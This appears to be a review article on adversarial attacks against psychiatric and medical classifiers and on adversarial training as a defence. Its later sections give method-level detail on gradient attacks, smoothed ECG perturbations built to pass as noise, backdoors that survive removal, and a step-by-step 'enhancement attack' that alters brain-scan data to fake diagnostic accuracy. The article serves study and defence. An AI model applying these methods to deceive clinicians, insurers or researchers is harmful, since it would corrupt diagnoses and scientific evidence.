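# Adversarial attacks on mental-health classifiers, and adversarial training as a defence

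## How mental-health classifiers work and how they can be attacked

A mental-health classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a person has or is at risk of a psychiatric condition, using data such as a brain scan, a voice recording or several months of social-media posts. Researchers have built such models for depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, autism and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Like other machine-learning models, they are open to deliberate manipulation. An attacker can often change a model's answer by altering an input very slightly, in a direction calculated from the model itself, or can change the model by altering its training data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such manipulation. The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training so that it learns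 to classify the altered inputs correctly.

Most of the evidence comes from outside psychiatry. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) reviewed attacks on models that take bodily signals as input. They found attacks on brain-computer interfaces, heart and seizure monitors, and biometric logins, but none on systems that recognise emotion. They expected the same attacks to work on those systems too, because the models are similar.

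### What the classifiers take in and put out

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records how activity rises and falls across the brain, but classifiers seldom receive the raw scan. In *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023) used scans of 245 people from a UCLA dataset: 117 with no diagnosis, 46 with schizophrenia, 44 with bipolar disorder and 38 with ADHD. They divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how strongly the activity of every pair of regions was correlated. The result is a functional connectome, a table of 268 rows and 268 columns in which each pair appears twice. They therefore kept only the upper triangle, which left 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 numbers per person as the classifier's only input. On the unaltered data, their models chose the right group about 50% of the time, while answering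 "no diagnosis" for everybody would have scored 47.76%.

Speech and electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, are cheaper to collect. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) uses a dataset called MODMA that contains both. The dataset's speech part covers 52 people, 23 with major depressive disorder and 29 without, who read a short fable aloud and answered 18 questions based on clinical depression scales. Only 38 of them also had EEG recordings, three of which were too noisy to use. Samples this small are one reason to distrust the near-perfect scores that some EEG studies report. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia* gives another reason, leakage, which occurs when pieces of the same person's recording end up in both the training and test data.

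Other models combine several types of data. *TRI-DEP* (Nurfidausi, Mancini and Torroni, 2025) uses EEG, speech and text in one depression classifier, while *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) adds structured clinical records to the sound and wording of routine interviews. Wearable devices supply data on physical activity, sleep and heart rate, the most common inputs in the anxiety and depression studies covered by *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*.

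Whatever the input, the model usually reduces it to a list of numbers called features and combines them into a single score, the logit. It then converts the logit z into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. If the probability is above some threshold, the output counts as a diagnosis. (A model that chooses among several diagnoses calculates one logit for each.) Some developers use the probability as a risk level, to decide whom to follow up, and others train the model to predict a severity score. An attacker can change a diagnosis only by moving the probability across the threshold, whereas even a small push changes a severity score.

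Developers train such a model on data from people whose condition someone has already judged. The most trusted labels come from clinical interviews. Questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 (nine questions about depressive symptoms) are cheaper but no substitute. *Interaction of artificial intelligence, mental disorders, and diverse data modalities* describes a decision tree that predicted the diagnosis of major depression from PHQ-9 answers with 75% accuracy. Labels in social-media datasets mostly come from what users write about themselves. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, found that models trained on such proxy labels did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on actual patients.

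Clinicians also disagree with one another. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports, among criticisms of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, that repeated assessments of the same people for major depressive disorder in the manual's field trials agreed with a kappa of only 0.28. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. When labels vary this much without tampering, a few changed by an attacker look like ordinary disagreement.

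### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and access to the system. Developers need one because they can't make a model robust in general, only against changes of a specified kind and size. The usual vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

Their scheme first sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on integrity makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. For a depression classifier, that means making an ill person look well or a well person look ill. An attack on availability degrades the model for everyone until it is useless. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or the people in its training data, which is serious with psychiatric records but doesn't change the diagnosis. An attack is targeted if the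 attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction matters only when there are more than two possible answers. In the UCLA data, which has four groups, making the model classify a schizophrenia patient as having bipolar disorder is a different task from making it give any wrong answer.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest this could be an insider, or a designer who wants to see the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still attack it in two ways. One is to send the model many slightly different inputs and estimate from the outputs how to change the input. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this. The other is to train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and use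 the result against the real one. This works because attacks built on one model tend to succeed on another, a property called transferability. Several psychiatric datasets are public, which makes a substitute easy to train. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's design but not its parameters.

Access is where mental-health classifiers differ most from one another. There are roughly four places to get in:

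- **The recording.** People who write posts or wear a fitness band control what the model will receive almost completely, while a patient in a scanner controls very little. Outsiders can sometimes interfere as well. Wu and colleagues describe electrical pulses that an attacker adds to an EEG during acquisition, and a tool that intercepts and alters the Bluetooth traffic of a consumer headset.
- **The file.** Between the recording and the classifier lie storage, cleaning and feature extraction. An attacker with write access at this stage can set each feature separately.
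- **The training set.** Large psychiatric datasets pool contributions from many hospitals and laboratories, and one contributor can alter a share of the whole.
- **The model update.** In federated learning, hospitals or devices keep their own data and send a central server only the changes to a shared model. A dishonest participant can send a harmful change.

### Altering inputs and altering training data

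An evasion attack alters the input of a model that has already finished training. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is close to the original by some measure but is classified differently. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under that measure. In image research, the budget is a proxy for what a human eye would miss, but this proxy suits other types of data less well. No clinician reads through a connectome of 35,778 correlations, so an attacker can change one much more than a photograph before anyone notices. Words cannot shift by a small amount such as 0.02, so attackers who target text replace words or characters and try to keep the meaning. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares attacks on images of handwritten digits with mild edits to messages for a spam filter, and concludes that robustness depends on the type of data and that developers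 have to measure it for each type.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or modifies training examples so that the trained model makes errors. In the simplest form, label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by marking some depressed people as healthy. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the recordings but the labels remain correct, which suits an attacker who contributes data that someone else will label.

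An attacker who flips labels often has to change a large share of them to ruin a model for everybody, but far fewer to change the result for one chosen person. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) examines an attacker who can change only labels, wants a particular result for one case, and knows what family of models the victim uses but not how the victim trains it. It defines robustness as the smallest share of labels the attacker must change, which averaged as low as 3% in the experiments. For a dataset of 52 people, 3% would be one or two labels, but this only gives a sense of scale, since the figure varies with the data and was not measured on MODMA.

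A backdoor is a more elaborate kind of poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a faint pulse in a signal, to some training examples and gives them all the same label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label and outputs it whenever the trigger is present. It behaves normally on other inputs, so the usual accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor. The attacker must control both some of the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues classify the corruption of parameters or federated updates separately, as model poisoning, though an attacker can also use it to plant a backdoor.

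Rosenblatt and colleagues add an attacker with more access than any of these, a researcher who owns the whole dataset. In what they call an enhancement attack, the researcher can alter training and test data together so that classifiers look more accurate than they are, then publish the altered data for others to confirm the result. The attack deceives other scientists, funders and investors.

### Calculating an adversarial example

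A model learns by reducing its loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model, with parameters θ, gives an answer for input x that is far from the correct label y. During training, the developer adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed data, while in an evasion attack the attacker adjusts x to raise the loss and leaves θ fixed. Both use the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each number being adjusted. The same software can calculate the gradient for x as easily as for θ.

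Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ε is the step size. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula is based on the maximum norm, under which no single feature may change by more than ε.

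A single step works well if the loss rises steadily in one direction. In a deep neural network it may curve, so that the best direction at the start is no longer the best one halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and calculating the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings any feature that a step has moved further than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They started it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture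 has good experimental support on two image datasets, but it does not exclude rarer and worse examples that gradients fail to find.

### A worked example

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this fragility comes from simple addition over a great many features, so even simple models can have it. A connectome illustrates this because it contains many connections between brain regions, and small changes to each can add up to a large change in the model's output.

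Suppose a logistic model estimates the probability of a diagnosis from the 35,778 correlations in each UCLA scan. It multiplies each correlation by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the logit. Real weights vary, but to keep the sum simple, suppose each one is either 0.001 or −0.001. No single connection between brain regions then has much effect on the logit. The attacker can change each correlation by up to ε = 0.02, for example from 0.31 to 0.29.

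The attacker wants the patient to look healthy, so each feature with a positive weight goes down by 0.02 and each feature with a negative weight goes up by 0.02. Every one of these changes lowers the logit by 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, which is next to nothing. But all of them push the same way, and there are 35,778 of them:

35,778 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.72

A patient whose logit was 0.5, a probability of 0.62, now has a logit of about −0.22 and a probability of 0.45. That probability is below the 0.5 threshold, so the model no longer predicts the diagnosis. A budget of 0.014 would have been enough to change this patient's result. A patient with an original probability of 0.90 would need a budget of about 0.061, so confident predictions are harder to overturn, though the necessary change is still small.

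Random errors of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel. If each feature moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the logit would typically shift by about 0.004, roughly 190 times less than under attack. A classifier can thus be very stable under ordinary scanner noise and still fail against someone who knows the signs of its weights. An attack budget also needs to be stated with its distance measure, since moving every feature by 0.02 is a change of about 3.8 in Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

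The calculation assumes that the attacker can edit the finished table of correlations. The entries of a real table constrain one another because they all come from the same 268 time series, so not every set of 35,778 small edits corresponds to a scan that could exist. Rosenblatt and colleagues, who altered finished connectomes, note that changes to the raw scan may be less effective.

### Adversarial training

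If an attacker's best move is something one can calculate, a developer can calculate it too, during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two parts, one inside the other:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows, and E is the average over the people in the data. The inner part is the attack, a search for the allowed change that hurts the current model most. The outer part is the training, a search for parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. For each small batch of examples, the developer runs PGD on every example against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered versions correctly. The developer has to generate new attacks for each batch because the model keeps changing. With ten PGD steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation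 as usual.

For the logistic model, the inner problem has an exact answer. Let the label y be +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, let w be the weights and b the constant, and define the margin as m = y(w·x + b). The margin is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. Ordinary training minimises the average of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The worst change within the budget moves each feature by ε against the correct answer, as in the worked example, and so lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

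log(1 + e^−(m − ε‖w‖₁))

This subtraction is the only change. In the example, ‖w‖₁ is 35.778 and the amount subtracted is the same 0.72. A person counts as safely classified only if the margin exceeds that amount, so the best model relies on weights that contribute enough to the diagnosis to justify their size and shrinks the thousands of tiny ones that contribute little to the diagnosis but add a good deal to ‖w‖₁. For a linear model, one FGSM step already produces the worst case, so PGD cannot improve on it.

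The formula resembles L1 regularisation, a common technique that adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty remains however well the model does, whereas adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin inside the loss. Once the margins are large, the loss is close to zero and the penalty fades. But a model that cannot yet separate patients from healthy people gets worse, because the subtraction reduces margins that are already too small.

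Deep networks have no such formula, so the evidence for them is experimental. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as the coin-toss calculation suggests, and the error rate was still 86.2%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 81.4%, so a doctor could not have used the confidence score as a warning. Mądry and colleagues trained networks with PGD. Under their strongest attacks, accuracy was more than 89% on digits but only 46% on small colour photographs. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attack than to classify unaltered images.

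Results of this kind always include clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy under a stated attack with a stated budget. In the digit experiments, adversarial training also slightly improved clean accuracy, but Vassilev and colleagues report that such training usually lowers it. For a psychiatric classifier with little accuracy to spare, that loss may decide whether the defence is worth using. Reported robust accuracy may also be too high, because developers have often tested defences against attacks weaker than those that later broke them. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Even a perfect solution of the min-max problem protects only against changes inside S. A model that withstands every shift of 0.02 may still fail at 0.03, or when the attacker makes large changes to a few features,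 and it has no particular protection against poisoned training data.

### Other techniques with a similar name

In much of the work on depression and autism with "adversarial" in its title, the word refers to one of two techniques in which parts of a system compete during training, for purposes unrelated to attackers.

Domain-adversarial training teaches a model to ignore who or where its data came from. Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026), in *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, applied it to recorded interviews in Italian. A depression model can easily learn to recognise individual voices instead of signs of illness, and then it fails on new patients. To prevent this, they added a component that tries to identify the speaker from the model's internal features. A gradient reversal layer reverses the training signal from this component, so the main network learns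 features that make speakers harder to tell apart. Clean accuracy on unfamiliar people rose by 2.5% to 93.2%. The training involves no altered recordings, and its formula contains no perturbation δ or perturbation limit ε.

Wen, Guo and colleagues had a similar aim with brain scans in *A Confounding Factors-Inhibition Adversarial Learning Framework for Multi-site fMRI Mental Disorder Identification* (2025). Their autism data came from 17 sites with different scanners and settings, and a model can learn these site differences as well as signs of the disorder. They trained one component to recover site characteristics from the features and the rest of the model to prevent this. The model reached 75.56% accuracy for autism and 68.92% for ADHD.

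They took the idea of alternating the two from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the artificial data from the real. Each improves by competing with the other. GANs are usually used to produce realistic images or recordings. In *ALERT*, Kang, Hua and colleagues (2026) adapted this competition to detect depression from social-media posts. One component reconstructs posts that the system has hidden, and a second tries to tell the reconstructions from what the user wrote. Neither is used after training. They describe the resulting system as more robust, meaning that it is less likely to mistake a bad week after a failed exam for depression.

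## The first attacks on medical images and heart recordings

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first image-reading algorithm that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. That same month, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* how easily someone could manipulate such algorithms. None of the algorithms they attacked was psychiatric, but they also explained who might want to attack a medical classifier and why, and much of that argument applies to psychiatry.

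### Three imaging classifiers

The team used public data to build three classifiers: one to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye; one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays; and one to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from the same network, already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team then trained it further on the medical images.

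They attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.02, which left changes too small to see. They ran this attack in a white-box version and in a black-box version, with a second model of the same design as the substitute. They also made adversarial patches, which are visible but work on any image, because the team optimised each one over many images, positions and rotations. As a control they pasted in ordinary patches, made from the images that the classifier had assigned most confidently to the diagnosis they wanted. The accuracy of each classifier was as follows:

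| Images | Eye | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Each classifier had only two possible answers, so one that had merely stopped working would still be right some of the time. An accuracy of 0% means the attacker chose every answer. The classifiers' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%.

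The black-box figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, pointed out that all earlier black-box studies of medical images, including this one, had trained the attacker's substitute on the same data as the target. They varied what the two models had in common and measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one. On eye photographs, the AUC of a target pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.94 to 0.00 when the substitute had the same design and was also pretrained on ImageNet. It fell only to 0.80 when the substitute had started from random weights. On lymph-node slides, where pretraining had not improved accuracy, it didn't help the attacker either. Training the substitute on different patients also weakened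 the attack considerably, and targets trained from scratch on small datasets were hardly affected.

Many psychiatric datasets are small, so this last result is encouraging for a hospital that trains a model from scratch on its own patients' data. A developer who adapts a public pre-trained network using a public dataset has much less protection.

### Why medicine might attract attackers

Finlayson and colleagues argued that medicine is unusually exposed to adversarial attacks, mainly because payment depends on the diagnosis. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and by one estimate medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to diagnosis and treatment codes, and some doctors and hospitals "upcode", choosing codes that pay more than their work warrants. Insurers therefore ask for test results as proof. The team expected them to eventually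 ask for confirmation by an algorithm as well, and anyone who could change the algorithm's answer could then change the payment.

Their example was a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could try to stop such fraud by running every photograph through a melanoma classifier before paying, but a dishonest dermatologist could then add adversarial noise to the photographs. An insurer can also have a reason to alter images. If the rules oblige it to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier finds retinopathy, it gains by making mild cases look healthy.

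If an attacker alters only borderline images, the tampering is hard to prove, because specialists often disagree about such images and a human reviewer has no clear error to point to. Medical software is also slow to change, so a known weakness may remain unfixed for years. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the international disease codes, although its replacement had come out in 1990.

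Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues took the argument to a wider audience in the journal *Science* with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). One of their hypothetical cases comes close to psychiatry. An insurer's algorithm reads a patient's notes, rates the risk of opioid abuse as high and refuses a prescription. The doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and the rating drops to low. The doctor may sincerely believe that the patient needs the drug, so not every attacker is a fraudster. (The second change is less innocent than it looks, since psychiatrists long treated abuse and dependence as separate diagnoses.)

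### Easier ways to cheat

A fraudster, however, doesn't need gradients. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that researchers working on defences had concentrated on tiny changes without asking whether a real attacker would be limited to them. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright detectors by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. The changes are obvious, but viewers don't mind. Similarly, our dermatologist could send in a photograph of somebody else's melanoma.

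Finlayson and colleagues answered that insurers can detect swapped images. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and check whether anyone has submitted it before. Adversarial noise passes both checks because the altered image is still the patient's own. If they are right, fraudsters will start with swapped images and turn to adversarial noise once insurers catch the swaps.

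The answer is less convincing for heart recordings, because people can forge those too. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Eberz and colleagues on systems that identify people by their heartbeat. The attackers converted their own recordings to resemble the victim's and could feed them to the sensor from an ordinary audio player. Specialists can't be relied on to spot a fabricated recording either. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists judged 50 recordings, some real and some generated by a model, and got 52%, 44% and 44% right, about the same as guessing. The developers meant the model to help with diagnosis, but a forger could use a similar one.

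There is also very little evidence of real attacks. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, which includes psychiatry, although cruder manipulation of billing was extremely common. Their statement is now old, and an attack designed to go unnoticed may well go unrecorded. But evidence is also scarce in network security, where there are many skilled attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to evade detection.

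How often attacks happen matters because defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) calculates how much accuracy an organisation should be willing to give up for a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on others, and that all errors are equally serious. The most accuracy worth giving up is then A × p. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, that is 0.95 percentage points.

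For a depression classifier that is right 75% of the time and faces one attack in every thousand inputs, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable loss of 0.075 points, which hardly any defence could meet. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. If the attack did a hundred times as much harm, a loss of almost seven points would be worth accepting. Opposite decisions about the same defence could therefore be reasonable for a screening app and a test of fitness to fly.

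### Which motives carry over to psychiatry

Hiding a condition is the motive that carries over most easily to mental-health classifiers. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, list patients among the possible attackers because some might disguise an irregular heartbeat to avoid paying for treatment. People with a psychiatric diagnosis may have more than money at stake, and have a strong reason to appear well when they apply for a job, a life-insurance policy or a pilot's licence.

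But such a person can usually just deny the symptoms if the classifier relies on a questionnaire or an interview. An adversarial attack is worth the trouble only when an institution trusts a recording more than the person's own account, as it might with a brain scan or several months of wristband data. The wristband is the more likely target because the applicant controls it.

Feigning an illness to obtain benefits or a lighter sentence works in much the same way. Exaggerating symptoms is easier than attacking a classifier, unless a classifier is used to detect exaggeration. Deceiving a court is harder than deceiving an insurer, though. Insurers process billions of claims a year and examine few of them closely, while the opposing side in a trial can hire an expert and demand the original recording.

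A clinic that earns a fee for each treatment session gains financially from positive results, whatever the illness. Finlayson and colleagues also imagined a company that tests a drug by comparing readings from wearable devices before and after treatment, and adds adversarial noise to the later readings. The same attack would work in an antidepressant trial if the regulator accepted activity or sleep data as evidence of recovery.

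The case for expecting sabotage by a rival company is weaker. Neither Finlayson's team nor Ono's lists competitors among the likely attackers. A rival could contribute poisoned recordings to a public dataset, but this would harm everyone who trained on it, possibly including the rival. Embarrassing a competitor's product in public would be simpler. Raff and colleagues recall that Twitter users needed no technical skill to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages.

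Disputed diagnoses are probably a bigger problem for psychiatry than for dermatology. A pathologist can examine a suspicious mole under a microscope and show that the classifier was wrong. Depression has no such test, so a false result could go uncorrected for a long time.

### Smoothing an attack on a heart recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages, which doctors read as a line on a chart. It is more like the signals used in several psychiatric classifiers, such as EEGs and wearable-sensor data, than a photograph is. It is also harder than a photograph to alter without anyone noticing. To show why, in *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) took a series of numbers between −1 and 1, changed a few of them by 0.1, and displayed both versions as shades of grey and as curves. The differences were much more obvious in the curves.

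Ordinary PGD makes this worse because it uses only the sign of the gradient. It tends to push one voltage up by the full step and the next down by the same amount, whatever the shape of the heartbeat, so the trace has small square steps that no heart produces.

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), the preprint of a 2020 *Nature Medicine* article, Han, Hu and colleagues found a way to remove the steps. They attacked a 13-layer network that sorted recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms, and noise. The data were 8,528 recordings from a public competition, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. The network was 88% accurate on unaltered recordings.

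They replaced each value in the perturbation with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If r is the perturbation before smoothing, the altered recording is

x′ = x + (1/5) · (r ∗ K₁ + r ∗ K₂ + … + r ∗ K₅)

where ∗ stands for the averaging and each K is a bell-shaped set of weights, the narrowest covering 5 consecutive voltages and the widest 19. At 300 measurements a second, 19 voltages last about 0.06 seconds.

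Suppose, for simplicity, that the smoothing averages five values with equal weights. If the perturbation is +10 for a while and then drops to −10, averaging turns that single drop of 20 into five drops of 4 (10, 6, 2, −2, −6, −10), which looks like a gentle slope. But if the perturbation alternates between +10 and −10 at every measurement, averaging shrinks it to ±2, and most of the attack is lost. Because smoothing a finished attack could weaken it this much, Han and colleagues used a PGD attack only as a starting point. They then ran PGD again on r, calculating the loss after the smoothing each time, so that the search favoured slower waves that survive it.

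The smoothed white-box attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly. Adversarial recordings were also easy to find. The team made 1,000 versions of one successful example by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them.

### What doctors could see

Han's team then asked two doctors, one of them a specialist in heart rhythms, whether the original and altered recordings in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same diagnostic class. On average the doctors said yes for 246.5 pairs, so the alterations that fooled the network rarely changed what a recording meant to a human reader.

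In a stricter test, the doctors had to pick the altered recording from each pair. They were right about 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack. The team called the smoothed recordings indistinguishable from the originals, which is a little too strong. Someone who guesses on 100 pairs will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so one doctor's score of 59% could be luck, but the rhythm specialist's 65% probably wasn't.

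Chen and colleagues dealt with the same problem by measuring roughness directly. They calculated how much the perturbation changes from each voltage reading to the next, took the variance of those changes, and searched for an attack that kept the variance small. A perturbation that raises the whole trace by a constant scores zero, because the shape stays the same. With this measure, they could make the classifier assign nearly every recording to any class they chose. They also asked 57 people without medical training to compare these attacks with others that limited only the total size of the change. In 81% of comparisons, most viewers thought the smooth version was closer to the original.

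Three cardiologists gave every altered recording in Chen's test the same diagnosis as its original. They noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise. Whether changes pass as ordinary noise is probably the most realistic standard for a medical signal, since a doctor in a clinic expects some noise and has no clean original for comparison. This standard is easier for an attacker to meet than making the trace look untouched. EEGs and wristband data are noisy too, so an attacker may have similar freedom to alter them, though the results from heart recordings don't show exactly how much.

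### Attacking a live recording

Han's attack requires the complete recording in advance, as does Chen's when aimed at stored files. An attacker who interferes while the patient is still wearing the electrodes doesn't know exactly when the recording starts or what the next heartbeat will look like. The device also filters out some frequencies, which may remove part of the attack.

Chen and colleagues simulated these conditions. They calculated a perturbation from one recording, filtered it, shifted it in time at random and added it to other recordings of the same class. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time for every pair of classes. In most cases the success rate fell considerably as they shortened the perturbation from 30 seconds towards 5, so an attacker would have to keep interfering for a while. They did not test the attack on a real device because they lacked the equipment.

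Ono and colleagues did try attacking a live recording, with much poorer results. They designed a short pulse to make any heartbeat look like a particular kind of irregular beat. It worked up to 65% of the time on stored data. They then attached an electrode to a healthy volunteer and used a computer and signal converters to mix the pulse into the live signal. Only three to five of the 40 pulses sent in two minutes produced a false irregular beat. Without an attack, the classifier mislabelled about 12 of the volunteer's beats over the same length of time. The pulses were also large enough for a specialist to notice, and the team had full knowledge of the model. They concluded that the most likely attacker was a hospital employee with access to both the device and the classifier.

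Ordinary interference can do comparable damage. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* reports that patient movement and shifting electrodes lowered a classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by roughly 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how the researchers had converted the signal into an image. A patient can therefore spoil a recording just by moving, and needs an attack only to obtain a particular false diagnosis.

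Later work extended the attacks to other medical signals, mostly in stored data. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Newaz and colleagues on a monitoring system that combined ten vital signs, including blood pressure, breathing and blood sugar. Both altered inputs and poisoned training data made four classifiers much less accurate. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in pre-trained networks, so that a hospital that downloaded and adapted one would also get its backdoor. The backdoors survived several common removal methods, including further training, in both heartbeat and brain-scan classifiers.

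## Manipulated brain scans and psychiatric diagnosis

Attacks on eye photographs and heart recordings make a classifier give wrong answers, but in the best-documented attack on psychiatric brain scans, a researcher alters a dataset so that classifiers seem to diagnose people accurately when they can't. Rosenblatt and colleagues, who developed this "enhancement attack", used the UCLA connectomes of people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, ADHD or no diagnosis. On the original data, their classifiers were about 50% accurate, barely better than answering "no diagnosis" every time. With 245 people, chance alone can move accuracy by six points in either direction, so the classifiers may have learned nothing about the diagnoses.

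A scan that could separate these four groups would be valuable because psychiatrists have no laboratory test for any of the three disorders. The team imagine a scientist manipulating the data to get a more publishable result, or a start-up doing so to raise its valuation. They also mention a highly cited line of Alzheimer's research that was suspected of using manipulated images. Critics of that research could examine the images, whereas here they would have only a table of correlations.

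### Pushing every scan towards its own diagnosis

Researchers with a small dataset usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the people into equal parts called folds, train on all the folds but one, test on the fold they left out, and repeat until every fold has had its turn. The enhancement attack divides the data in the same way, but the attacker alters the people in the left-out fold instead of testing the model on them. With five folds of 49 people, it would go as follows:

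1. Set aside the first 49 people and train a model on the other 196.
2. For each of the 49, calculate the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to that person's connectome, and scale it to a length of 1.
3. Replace the connectome x with x − λg, where λ is the size of the step.
4. Return the 49 altered connectomes to the dataset, set aside the next 49 people, and train a new model. Continue until everyone's connectome has changed once.

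The main difference from an evasion attack is the minus sign in the third step, which lowers the loss instead of raising it and so makes the model more confident of the correct diagnosis. With two groups and a linear model, the gradient is proportional to the model's weights w. The attacker adds a small multiple of w to every patient's connectome and subtracts the same amount from every healthy person's. The attacker has to look up each person's diagnosis to know whether to add or subtract, so the altered scan faintly encodes that diagnosis.

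Each of the five folds has its own model, but any two training sets of 196 people have 147 people in common, so the models learn similar weights. The attacker therefore shifts the scans of everyone with a given diagnosis in nearly the same direction. For neural networks, the attack worked best when the altered scans from one fold went into the training data for the next. For simpler models, it worked better to make all the changes at the end.

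The team then tested the altered dataset as an outsider would, with a new round of cross-validation. They used three classifiers: logistic regression, a small three-layer neural network, and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 99% with all three. The correlation between the original and altered data was 0.99.

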